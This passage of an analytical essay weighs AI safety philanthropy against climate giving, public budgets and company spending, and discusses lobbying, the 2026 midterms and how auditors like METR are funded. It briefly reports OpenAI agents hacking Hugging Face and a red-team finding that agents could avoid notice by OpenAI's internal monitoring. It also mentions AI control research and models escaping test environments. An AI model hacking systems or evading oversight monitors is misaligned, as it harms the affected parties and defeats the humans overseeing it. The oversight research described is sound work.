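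No one can assign national laws at random, but funders could register each campaign before it starts, with its budget, the clauses it hopes to change and an independent forecast of what the law will contain without the campaign. After ten years, the register would show how often those clauses turned out closer to the campaign's goals than forecast, counting the campaigns that failed.

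## What AI safety philanthropy pays for and whom it influences

AI safety donors directly fund much of the field's ordinary work. In 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Coefficient also gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

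Philanthropists also spend large sums directly on training. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, an essay for individual donors, reports that Coefficient gave nearly $40 million in 2025 to MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

Funding meant to influence others goes mostly to people who advise governments or inform the public. Coefficient has paid two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, to study how computer chips could enforce limits on AI and how thieves might steal a model. It also supports a centre at Georgetown University that compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors for policymakers, and has paid for a policy fellowship.

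### How much goes to each

The table sorts the giving expected in 2026. It covers the grants and funders on Manifund's list whose purpose is reasonably clear, and the last column is a judgement.

| Recipient or funder | 2026 ($m) | Direct or influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 | Direct |
| Redwood Research (two years) | 70 | Mostly direct |
| Schmidt Sciences' academic grants | 20 | Direct |
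| BlueDot Impact's small grants | 11 | Mostly direct |
| Tsimerman's institute | 10 | Direct |
| Astralis Foundation's grants | 100 | Mostly influence |
| Epoch AI (three years) | 68 | Mostly influence |
| Everything else | about 1,410 | Unknown |

Of the roughly $440 million with a clear purpose, 62% is direct funding and 38% is influence funding. Epoch AI is a borderline case, because its public data on AI progress informs governments but is also research. Counting it as direct would lower the influence share to 23%. A reasonable guess is that influence funding makes up a quarter to two-fifths of AI safety giving, compared with one-third to two-thirds for climate foundations. But this guess is based on less than a quarter of the year's expected giving, and data on the rest could easily change it.

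Grant databases can't fill the gap yet. By November, Coefficient's public list of AI grants for 2026 totaled $241 million, but it omitted the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute, which together are worth about the same amount. The 2025 list is also incomplete, since it shows $324 million for the whole AI fund, while Coefficient reports $351 million for only part of that work.

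Policy grants are also hard to count. The essay for donors searched 158 Coefficient grants from 2025 for the word "policy" and found only three. A commenter named five more recipients, including the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, each of which received more than $1 million.

Some grants would be hard to classify even with complete records. For example, a grant might fund a training course that prepares some students to work in laboratories and others to work in ministries.

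### Tests and methods that others took up

Coefficient Giving funded Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks that measure how well AI models can hack. Coefficient says that national AI safety institutes have adopted Cybench and that it is now a standard part of pre-release testing. Its account does not include the grant amount. A company has little reason to build such a test for its rivals, but a university can build one that every tester can use.

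Widespread use of Cybench is good evidence that testers found it helpful, but not that any company behaved differently. Evidence of that would be a company delaying a release or strengthening its safeguards because of a worrying score. Without the gift, somebody else might have built a similar test a year later, in which case the gift paid for one year of better testing.

Redwood Research developed methods for keeping AI models under control even if the models try to get around their safeguards. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, now work on these methods too. This is stronger evidence of influence, because Redwood pioneered the approach. Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million in 2025, but the institute was already doing this work by October of that year, so earlier grants deserve most of the credit.

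Redwood's staff have also helped in an emergency. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, over several days. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped run an independent investigation. Donors had already spent years funding the expertise that OpenAI's critics and customers needed after the hack.

Philanthropy also influences governments and companies by paying to train people who later work there. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies or in the US government. BlueDot's former students include staff at the United Nations and the UK institute. Many of these people were looking for such jobs before they applied, so the programmes can't be credited with all of these careers. MATS could estimate its effect by comparing its alumni's careers with those of applicants it narrowly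 turned down.

Some donors fund a government programme directly. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences, along with several AI companies, have backed the UK institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. Nobody has published what each backer gave.

Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is trying to change companies' behaviour with a prize. The fund offers $5–20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies check one another for dangers such as a model escaping from its test environment. The prize is tiny next to these companies' budgets, but it might help employees who already favour inspections persuade their managers.

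Influence can also work against a donor's aims. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to study extinction risk from AI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to his own lead donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, whose stated mission was to build AI with general abilities. The field may have been safer because DeepMind's founders took the risk seriously, or the money may have started the race to build such AI sooner. Either way, the introduction probably affected the industry more than most grants have.

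### Campaigns over AI laws

In August 2024, Coefficient gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress for AI safeguards. According to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, the group helped organise a letter against a federal ban on state AI laws, signed by 260 state lawmakers split almost evenly between the parties. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, reports that Congress rejected such a ban twice in 2025.

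The timing is consistent with the grant having had an effect, but the people who signed the letter had their own reasons to object, because a ban would have taken power away from them. If the grant raised the chance of defeating the ban by one percentage point, it was a good use of money as long as preserving state laws was worth at least $300 million of ordinary safety work. A donor could reasonably believe that it was. The victory was incomplete, though, because President Trump signed an order limiting state AI regulation that December.

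Advocates have had mixed results in the states. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group, co-sponsored a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. The group's spending rose from about $140,000 in 2023 to $2.4 million in 2024, according to Siviq. The governor vetoed the bill after heavy industry lobbying. A year later, California and New York were among the states that passed transparency laws, according to Sludge (2026).

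The vetoed bill may have helped the later California law pass, since the first campaign made legislators familiar with the subject and Scott Wiener wrote both bills. But by 2025 AI was a much bigger issue, and lawmakers across the country introduced more than 1,000 AI measures, so some sort of transparency law may have been likely anyway.

Other campaigns failed. The Center for AI Policy drafted a federal bill to license advanced AI, then closed without getting a licensing law passed. Any estimate of what AI policy grants achieve should count its cost, just as an estimate for climate grants should count the cost of the failed cap-and-trade campaign.

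### Safety budgets or the industry's conduct

If AI safety advocates could influence only government and company spending on safety, they would have far less money to influence than climate advocates do.

The model used earlier for climate shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose all safety work costs $1 billion a year, and donors spend $170 million, roughly the influence funding in the table, trying to make that work more useful. Let k be the percentage gain in usefulness from 1% more influence funding. Another dollar of influence funding would then do more good than another dollar of research only if k were above 0.17. The climate evidence supported a k of 0.03 at most. Influence funding on this scale is therefore hard to justify unless it can affect something much larger than safety budgets.

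The AI industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but this money is unlike climate finance. Unlike investment in wind farms, which helps solve the problem climate donors care about, investment in more powerful AI models may worsen the problem AI safety donors care about. AI safety advocates mostly want to change what companies do with their models, and they could succeed without moving much money.

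This makes leverage in dollars a misleading measure. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 1% chance of winning a law that makes ten developers each spend $20 million a year on testing for five years:

- money moved if the campaign succeeds: 10 × $20 million × 5 = $1 billion
- expected money moved: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

A law could achieve more than donors could by paying for the tests themselves, even though the leverage is only 1. Donor-funded tests reach only the companies that agree to them, and those companies can ignore the results. A law could apply to every developer and let a regulator stop a dangerous release. Most of its value would then come from preventing such releases, and that value would not appear in any budget.

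Changing conduct by law is also more all-or-nothing. A bill that falls one vote short has usually done no good, whereas a campaign that shifts half the money it hoped to has done half the good. Even if the bill passes, someone has to enforce it, and a later Congress can override it. Some climate campaigns also work by changing conduct rather than shifting money. Beyond Coal, for example, changed when power companies closed their plants, whatever they then did with the money.

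People disagree about whether such a law would reduce the danger. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups spending money on AI politics, summarises the views of the best-funded opponents of state regulation, who think it protects established companies from new competitors and helps China. If they are right about China, a successful campaign for the law could put less careful developers ahead and might make AI less safe. This disagreement matters more to the value of AI policy gifts than any uncertainty about how much is given.

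### One hundred million dollars against $310,000

Supporters of AI safety laws face much better-funded opponents, though both spending figures in the essay for donors need correcting. The essay says the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, over 300 times the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the largest AI safety group of its legal type.

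*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* confirms that the top technology and AI companies spent more than $100 million on lobbying in 2025, passing that mark for the first time, led by Meta with $26.3 million. That total covers lobbying on all issues, and companies like Meta and Amazon lobby on far more than AI. Particle News reported a narrower count of $71 million for eight firms, including $8.3 million from ByteDance, which was fighting to keep TikTok's American business.

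Bloomberg Government counted by subject and found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first nine months of 2025. That figure covers clients in every industry but leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI that year, 26% of all federal lobbyists, though for many of them AI was a small part of the job. So $100 million is a fair order of magnitude for lobbying on AI, but nobody knows how much of that lobbying opposed safety rules.

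The $310,000 figure is too low because it leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has the same legal form. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 of lobbying in one quarter in an official filing. Legis1 puts the group's total at $2.81 million from April 2024 to early 2026, or about $1.4 to $1.6 million a year. That total could count the $980,000 the group paid to outside firms twice, because the group's own filings should already include it. If so, the yearly figure is about $1 million.

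The largest safety group therefore spent roughly three to five times as much as the essay claimed, which lowers the ratio to between 60 and 110 to one. Some of the group's lobbying was about other subjects, such as a law against sharing intimate images without consent.

AI companies don't all lobby for the same policies, either. Anthropic, which develops AI models and supports some safety rules, spent $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbying topics included AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity. Anthropic was thus spending more than twice as much as the largest safety nonprofit, partly on the same cause.

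The essay lists several defeats that followed industry lobbying. One was a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before selling to rival countries. It passed the Senate as part of a defence bill but was left out of the final version. That year, the chipmaker Nvidia increased its lobbying spending about sevenfold, to $4.95 million. Nvidia may well have caused the bill's removal, but that claim calls for as much caution as the claim that a $3 million grant saved state AI laws.

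### What the tax rules do to gifts

American tax law discourages donors from funding lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to an ordinary charity, known as a 501(c)(3), from their taxable income, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby without limit, but donors can't deduct gifts to it.

The essay works through the case of a donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity. She can't deduct the first $25,000, and she saves 35% of the rest:

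- tax saved: 35% × $975,000 = $341,250
- real cost of the gift: $1,000,000 − $341,250 = $658,750

For the same personal cost, she could give a lobbying group $658,750. A dollar of lobbying would have to do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research for her to prefer the lobbying group. The essay argues that it does, because research organisations already have tens of millions of dollars and lobbying groups don't.

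Foundations don't have this choice of tax treatment. They can support a social welfare organisation only for non-partisan work, and they have to document how it uses the money, so most don't. These rules partly explain why so much AI safety giving goes to research and training, but large funders also seem to be wary of the subject itself. A commenter on the essay pointed out that charities that campaign publicly about AI are short of money too, although foundations could easily fund them.

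When Coefficient invests in AI companies, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it doesn't profit from the rules its grantees recommend. This is meant to make its policy grants more credible.

### The 2026 midterm elections

In 2026 the money on the two sides was much closer to even, at least in elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action, a social welfare organisation that favours AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. According to Gage, Anthropic had given it $40 million by November. It is unclear how much of this is philanthropy, since Anthropic could benefit from rules that bind its competitors. The organisation's policy is not to name its other donors, which Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*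 criticises.

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage counts $27.9 million spent by committees that want light regulation and $44.4 million by committees that want more regulation. Leading the Future, the main network on the light-regulation side, got money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

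Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Candidates who favoured regulation generally did well. Two committees attacked 11 politicians they saw as too close to the AI industry, and all 11 lost.

These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day and most of the 11 were Republicans. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost, as would probably have happened if it had spent nothing. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) was written for an organisation that wants stronger AI rules, but it also calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues.

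The industry's money may have had more effect in the primaries, where party loyalty doesn't decide the result. Leading the Future's affiliates opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill, and he lost. A fairer test of either side's spending would compare the swing in districts where it spent money with the swing in similar districts where it didn't.

Voters also voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. AI safety donors probably had little to do with those results. Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as an elite-led project that focuses on technical questions and gets less public attention than climate change. The voters were objecting to what companies wanted to build near their homes, but they have given politicians a reason to be tougher on AI companies, much as worries about energy security helped renewables without any effort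 from climate donors.

Congress has not yet acted on that mood. The main proposals of 2026 would let the federal government test the most advanced models and block dangerous ones, but none had become law by early December. Earlier bills would protect whistleblowers at AI companies and encourage independent audits. Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Jay Obernolte, both Republicans, have kept pressing for a federal law that would override state laws, so advocates who want a national safety law must also spend money defending existing rules in California and New York.

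## Does government and company money replace gifts for AI safety?

If governments and AI companies already paid for the work that donors support, a low giving total would be poor evidence that AI safety is short of money. Governments pay for some of this work but spend much less than donors. Companies may spend more than donors, but none of the leading developers publishes a figure.

### What governments spend

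The largest public body devoted to AI safety is probably the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research. The British science and technology ministry budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2030, enough to continue its existing work (DSIT, 2025). £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, about $1.34 to the pound. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to the alignment organisation Resolution therefore equals about two years of the institute's budget.

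The British government promised the institute £120 million on top of this plan in October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period the new money covers. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have a total of about £100 million ($134 million) a year.

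Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts CAISI's budget at $11 million. The White House asked Congress to raise this to $28 million for fiscal 2027, while cutting funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million. Congress was still considering the request in June 2026. Some of the increase would go to work with little connection to safety, such as promoting American AI abroad.

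The US also has AI Forge, a programme run by the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It pays university teams to study how to explain what AI models do, keep them under control and protect them from attack. No total budget is public. Manifund lists one-year awards of about $1.5 million each, so ten to thirty awards a year would cost $15–45 million.

ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, has £220 million ($295 million) for 2026/27, but most of it goes to other sciences. Its best-known AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, launched with £59 million, or about $20 million a year if spread over four years.

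The table adds these up for 2026. The high column doubles ARIA's figure to allow for its other safety work. The line for other countries is a guess, informed by Canada's promise of C$50 million over five years (about US$7 million a year) for its safety institute.

| Public programme | Low ($m) | High ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 80 | 80 |
| CAISI | 11 | 11 |
| AI Forge | 15 | 45 |
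| ARIA's safety work | 20 | 40 |
| Other countries | 10 | 40 |
| Total | about 140 | about 220 |

Donors expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, 8–13 times as much as governments. Even half of that would be at least four times as much as governments give.

The gap was smaller in earlier years. The same method gives public spending of $130–180 million in 2025, when gifts came to about $570 million. In 2024, governments spent perhaps $100 million, and recorded gifts came to $245 million. The public spending figure for 2024 assumes the UK spread the £100 million it set aside in 2023 for its institute's predecessor over two years.

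Governments are unlikely to outspend donors soon. The UK institute's extra money and the full CAISI request would together add about $70 million a year, less than 4% of the gifts expected in 2026.

### What AI companies spend

Companies employ some of the best-paid safety researchers and own most of the computing power that this research needs. Estimating what they spend on safety requires guessing the cost of both the researchers and the computing power.

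80,000 Hours thinks a few thousand people work on risks from advanced AI. Suppose 300–1,000 of them work for AI companies and each costs $1–1.5 million, including shares and overheads.

The computing power that companies devote to safety is harder to estimate. OpenAI made the most ambitious public promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which said the company would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this work less than a year later, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

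Epoch AI, in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Suppose all the leading companies together spent $40 billion in 2026 and used between 0.5% and 5% of it for safety:

- low: 300 × $1 million + 0.5% × $40 billion = $0.5 billion
- high: 1,000 × $1.5 million + 5% × $40 billion = $3.5 billion

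These inputs are guesses, and the result depends most on the share of computing that goes to safety. If every company devoted the share OpenAI once promised, safety computing alone would cost $8 billion, more than four times what donors expected to give.

Adding the three sources gives a total for the field in 2026. The low figure for gifts leaves out the OpenAI Foundation.

| Source | Low ($m) | High ($m) |
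|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 1,600 | 1,850 |
| Governments | 140 | 220 |
| AI companies | 500 | 3,500 |
| Total | about 2,200 | about 5,600 |

Gifts make up about 70% of the low estimate of total funding and a third of the high one. Under both estimates, donors are the main source of money outside the companies. Whether they are also the main source overall depends on company budgets that outsiders cannot check.

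The totals are well above the $1 billion listed for AI alignment and control in the 80,000 Hours career guide. That figure may be based on a narrower definition, but the gifts expected in 2026 would exceed it even without public or company money.

### How a broad definition multiplies the total

The October 2026 UK budget shows how much the definition matters. Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the budget included £40 million for a new unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their controls. Adding the AI Security Institute's £120 million brings the total for preventing severe harm from advanced AI to £160 million.

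The same package also included £165 million for defence against biological threats, £70 million for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence and £24 million for cyber security in public services. Counting them all would triple the total to £479 million. Some of this money would help if an AI model attacked a power grid or helped a terrorist make a virus. But it would also help against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics, and the government might have spent much of it anyway.

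Company spending can vary even more. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had spent around $5 billion on safety and security the previous year. Most of that went to keeping fraud, child abuse and other harmful material off its social networks. Counting it as AI safety would roughly double the high total for the whole field without any increase in research on controlling advanced AI.

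AI Forge is harder to divide because it pays for work with more than one use. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for applicants, includes secure test environments for AI agents whose goals may differ from their operators', which is similar to work Redwood Research does with donors' money. But it also includes methods for checking the results of AI-run scientific experiments, which would be useful even if AI posed no severe risk.

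A workable rule is to leave out of AI safety spending any work the funder would have paid for even without concern about severe harm from advanced AI. This rule leaves out most training that makes chatbots more polite, but it includes research on models that deceive their users.

### Money that fits no class

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are hard to classify because its wealth is tied to OpenAI. A grant to a university laboratory is still a gift, but counting a grant as independent funding would be misleading if the recipient's job were to criticise OpenAI.

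Little is known so far about where the foundation's safety money goes. Manifund reports that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September 2026. In June, it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but it had not published a list of grants by November.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has promised British researchers computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than half the AI Security Institute's planned budget. But the donation's value can differ for Nvidia and the researchers. Nvidia's gross profit margin is above 70%, so computing it would sell for $50 million might cost it less than $15 million to supply. If the researchers would otherwise have bought only $10 million of computing, the donation frees that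 $10 million for salaries and gives them $40 million of computing they would not have paid for.

The biosecurity laboratory in the UK budget will similarly receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Because the credits cannot pay for buildings or staff, it would be misleading to add the two sums and conclude that AI companies are funding two-thirds of the laboratory.

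The UK's Alignment Project is hard to classify because public bodies, companies and donors all pay into the same pool of more than £27 million ($36 million). OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that the pool supports 60 research projects in eight countries.

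The safest approach is to count each contribution once, under whoever paid it. OpenAI's £5.6 million is company money, and Schmidt Sciences' contribution belongs with its other gifts. Adding the whole £27 million to the field's total would count some of the money twice, because the AI Security Institute's budget and the donors' totals already include parts of it.

These classification problems barely change the comparison between gifts and public money. Gifts would still be about six times as large as public spending even with all $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation taken out of the giving total and Nvidia's $50 million a year added to public spending. Classification matters more for judging who is free to criticise an AI company.

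### What economists have found about crowding out

Government money can lead donors to give less, which is called crowding out, or to give more, which is called crowding in. Imagine a donor who wants a laboratory to have $10 million and pays for all of it. The government then taxes her $1 million and gives the money to the laboratory. If she cares only about the laboratory's total budget, she will cut her gift to $9 million, so the laboratory still has $10 million and she has paid the same amount in gifts and taxes combined.

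In the 1980s, the economists Peter Warr and Russell Roberts showed that under conditions like these, tax-funded grants could crowd out private gifts dollar for dollar. James Andreoni relaxed one of the conditions in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). If people also value the act of giving, a tax-funded grant doesn't fully replace their own gift, and they cut the gift by less than a dollar for each dollar of the grant.

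Studies of real charities have found everything from heavy crowding out to none. *An Accurate Measurement of the Crowd-Out Effect, Income Effect, and Price Effect for Charitable Contributions* (Kingma, 1989) found that when an American public radio station received another dollar from the government, its listeners gave about 13.5 cents less.

Andreoni and Payne (2011) found a much larger effect in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, using records from more than 8,000 American charities. Each extra dollar of government grants reduced gifts by about 75 cents. Almost all of the fall happened because charities spent less on fundraising after receiving a grant, rather than because donors decided the charity no longer needed them.

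*Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) compared charities that won grants from British national lottery money with charities that applied but were turned down. This avoided one weakness of this kind of research, which is that governments may choose charities whose other income is about to change. The grants did not reduce the winners' other income overall, and small charities benefited most.

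*Government Support and Charitable Donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the results of dozens of studies. On average, an extra dollar of government support reduced gifts by 64 cents in experiments but increased them by 6 cents in data from real charities. The difference makes sense because experimenters usually tell people exactly how much the government has given, which donors to real charities rarely know.

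### Would donors leave AI safety?

Large AI safety donors are more like the people in the experiments than like the hospice's supporters, because they employ staff to find out who else funds an organisation and they discuss grants with each other. If the UK government offered to cover an organisation's whole budget, Coefficient Giving would probably notice and reduce its own grant.

But a donor who stops funding one project can still fund others in the field. Suppose the UK institute takes over $10 million of model testing that Coefficient had planned to fund, and Coefficient gives the $10 million to a policy group instead. The government money fully crowds out the gift to testing, but total funding for AI safety still rises by $10 million. That gain is smaller than it looks only if the policy group would achieve less with the money than the testers would have.

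If the AI Security Institute spends an extra $54 million a year and donors respond as strongly as Andreoni and Payne found, gifts would fall by about $40 million, or 2% of the total expected for 2026. If donors instead respond like the average donor in the data from real charities, gifts would rise by about $3 million. Neither change would affect the comparison between public money and gifts.

Between 2024 and 2026, public money and gifts for AI safety both grew. This is weak evidence that public money doesn't replace gifts, since rapid progress in AI gave governments and donors the same reason to spend more. Gifts might have grown faster if governments had done nothing.

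Public money might also replace gifts by hiring the people those gifts would otherwise fund. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that much of the extra money the US government spent on research went into higher pay, because the supply of scientists could not grow quickly. He concluded that earlier estimates of what such spending achieved could be 30–50% too high. In AI safety, where Coefficient says good projects outnumber the people available, the effect could be at least as large.

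DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff. Some of them would probably work for donor-funded organisations if the institute did not exist. Donor-funded organisations also recruit from the institute. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously the institute's chief scientist, so part of Coefficient's $160 million paid for leadership that the government already had.

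Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates that each pound of public research spending leads to £2 of private research spending on average. Independent evidence points the same way, though less strongly. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by 5–6%.

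That finding comes mainly from defence research that companies could turn into products. Only some AI safety work fits that description. A company can sell a model that resists hackers, so public research on security could well lead it to invest more. DARPA hopes for this result from AI Forge, which starts with problems that have no "immediate commercial payoff" and tries to make them attractive to companies later. A company is much less likely to fund research that might show its best model is too dangerous to sell.

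Companies have also put little money into outside research through their joint fund, the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set it up in 2023 with more than $10 million. Manifund found no new grantees of the fund in 2026, and the fund appears to be closing.

### Outside scrutiny and how METR is paid

AI companies have the least reason to fund work that may embarrass them. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, published two examples of such work in October 2026.

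METR reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's risk report, which claimed that, as of July, Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR agreed with this conclusion as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It was much less impressed with the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell from the published evidence.

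For the other, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents working inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid notice. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models.

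The test may have led to that change, but OpenAI had other reasons to make it. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and customers and regulators were asking what it would do. Even so, the researchers gave OpenAI a specific list of weaknesses and the public a reason to check whether the company had fixed them.

METR's reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether its models could automate AI research. METR published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

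Philanthropy pays for most of this work. METR's listed funders include foundations such as Pew, Packard, Schmidt Sciences and Astralis, pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and others, and individual donors. METR also lists the UK AI Security Institute as a funder and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones.

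AI companies give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. If a company withdrew them after a harsh review, METR would have to spend donations on tokens or run fewer tests. METR has also been recommended for grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. This tie is much weaker than a payment from Anthropic, and METR's criticism of Anthropic in October suggests that it did not lead METR to review the company favourably.

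METR's rule on gifts from AI company employees may be fairly new. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individuals at AI companies and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The stricter rule costs METR money, since many AI company employees are both rich and worried about AI. Barnes also says fundraising limits how many people METR can hire, because it competes for staff with the companies it examines.

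Independently funded scrutiny has worked in other industries. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, but the researchers randomly selected some factories to have one assigned to them. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

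The experiment changed several things at once, so the source of payment may explain only part of the improvement. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an AI model would deceive its makers. Still, the experiment is a good reason to doubt that company money could simply replace gifts in this kind of work.

Government money is a better substitute for gifts than company money is. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the main developers. A government can also require companies to let reviewers in, which no foundation can do. METR could learn what Anthropic had left out of its public report only because Anthropic chose to show it, and a larger donation would not have forced the company to do so.

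Governments also have conflicts of interest. The UK wants OpenAI and Anthropic to provide up to £200 million in credits for its new laboratory while its AI Security Institute tests their models. CAISI is supposed to find dangers in American companies' models and also help the companies sell those models. A reviewer with other sources of money has less reason to soften a finding, though neither arrangement proves that an official has done so.

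Governments could also make companies pay for reviews without letting them choose their reviewers. A regulator could charge each leading developer a fee, pool the money and assign the reviews to qualified groups. A fee of $20 million from each of ten companies would raise $200 million a year, two and a half times the AI Security Institute's planned annual budget. Donors could then stop paying for most routine reviews, but they would still have reason to fund a few groups that take no money from the pool and can criticise both the regulator and the companies.

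## The comparison recalculated under each view

Suppose that climate change and severe harm from AI are equally important and equally hard to reduce. Few people believe this, but the assumption isolates the effect of funding. A donor who thinks climate change is five times as serious can divide each ratio below by five, and one who thinks AI is five times as serious can multiply by five.

Suppose also that returns diminish logarithmically, so that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money a field already has. Under each row's way of counting, the ratio in the table is then how many times as much good the next dollar would do in AI safety as in climate. The climate figures are for 2024, and the AI safety figures are for 2026 except in the top row. As in the earlier model, k is the percentage by which ordinary spending becomes more useful when influence funding rises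 by 1%.

| Comparison | Climate ($bn) | AI safety ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts, with AI safety in 2025 | 11.7–18.4 | 0.57 | 21–32 |
| Gifts, with AI safety expected in 2026 | 11.7–18.4 | 1.85 | 6–10 |
| All spending | 2,000 | 2.2–5.6 | 360–910 |
| All spending, with a tenfold discount on climate | 200 | 2.2–5.6 | 36–91 |
| Climate influence against AI safety work, k = 0.0075 | 2,000 | 2.2–5.6 | 360–910 |
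| Climate influence against AI safety work, k = 0.05 | 300 | 2.2–5.6 | 54–136 |
| Climate influence against AI safety work, k = 1 | 15 | 2.2–5.6 | 3–7 |
| Influence in both fields, same k | 15 | 1.85 | 8 |

### Gifts with gifts

ClimateWorks' estimate of climate giving in 2024 is 21–32 times the AI safety giving that Manifund counted for 2025, but only 6–10 times what Manifund expects for 2026. The ratio falls by more than two-thirds because Manifund expects AI safety giving to more than triple, while both comparisons use the same 2024 climate estimate.

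Neither ratio uses the same year for both fields. That is possible for 2024, but AI safety records for that year are poor. The $245 million on record gives a ratio of 48–75, and the $450–750 million implied by Coefficient Giving's claim gives 16–41.

Calculating a same-year ratio for 2026 requires guessing how much climate giving has grown since 2024. If it grew by 30% in both 2025 and 2026, the rate Menon and Dooley report for foundation grants in 2024, the ratio would be 11–17. If it did not grow, the ratio would still be 6–10.

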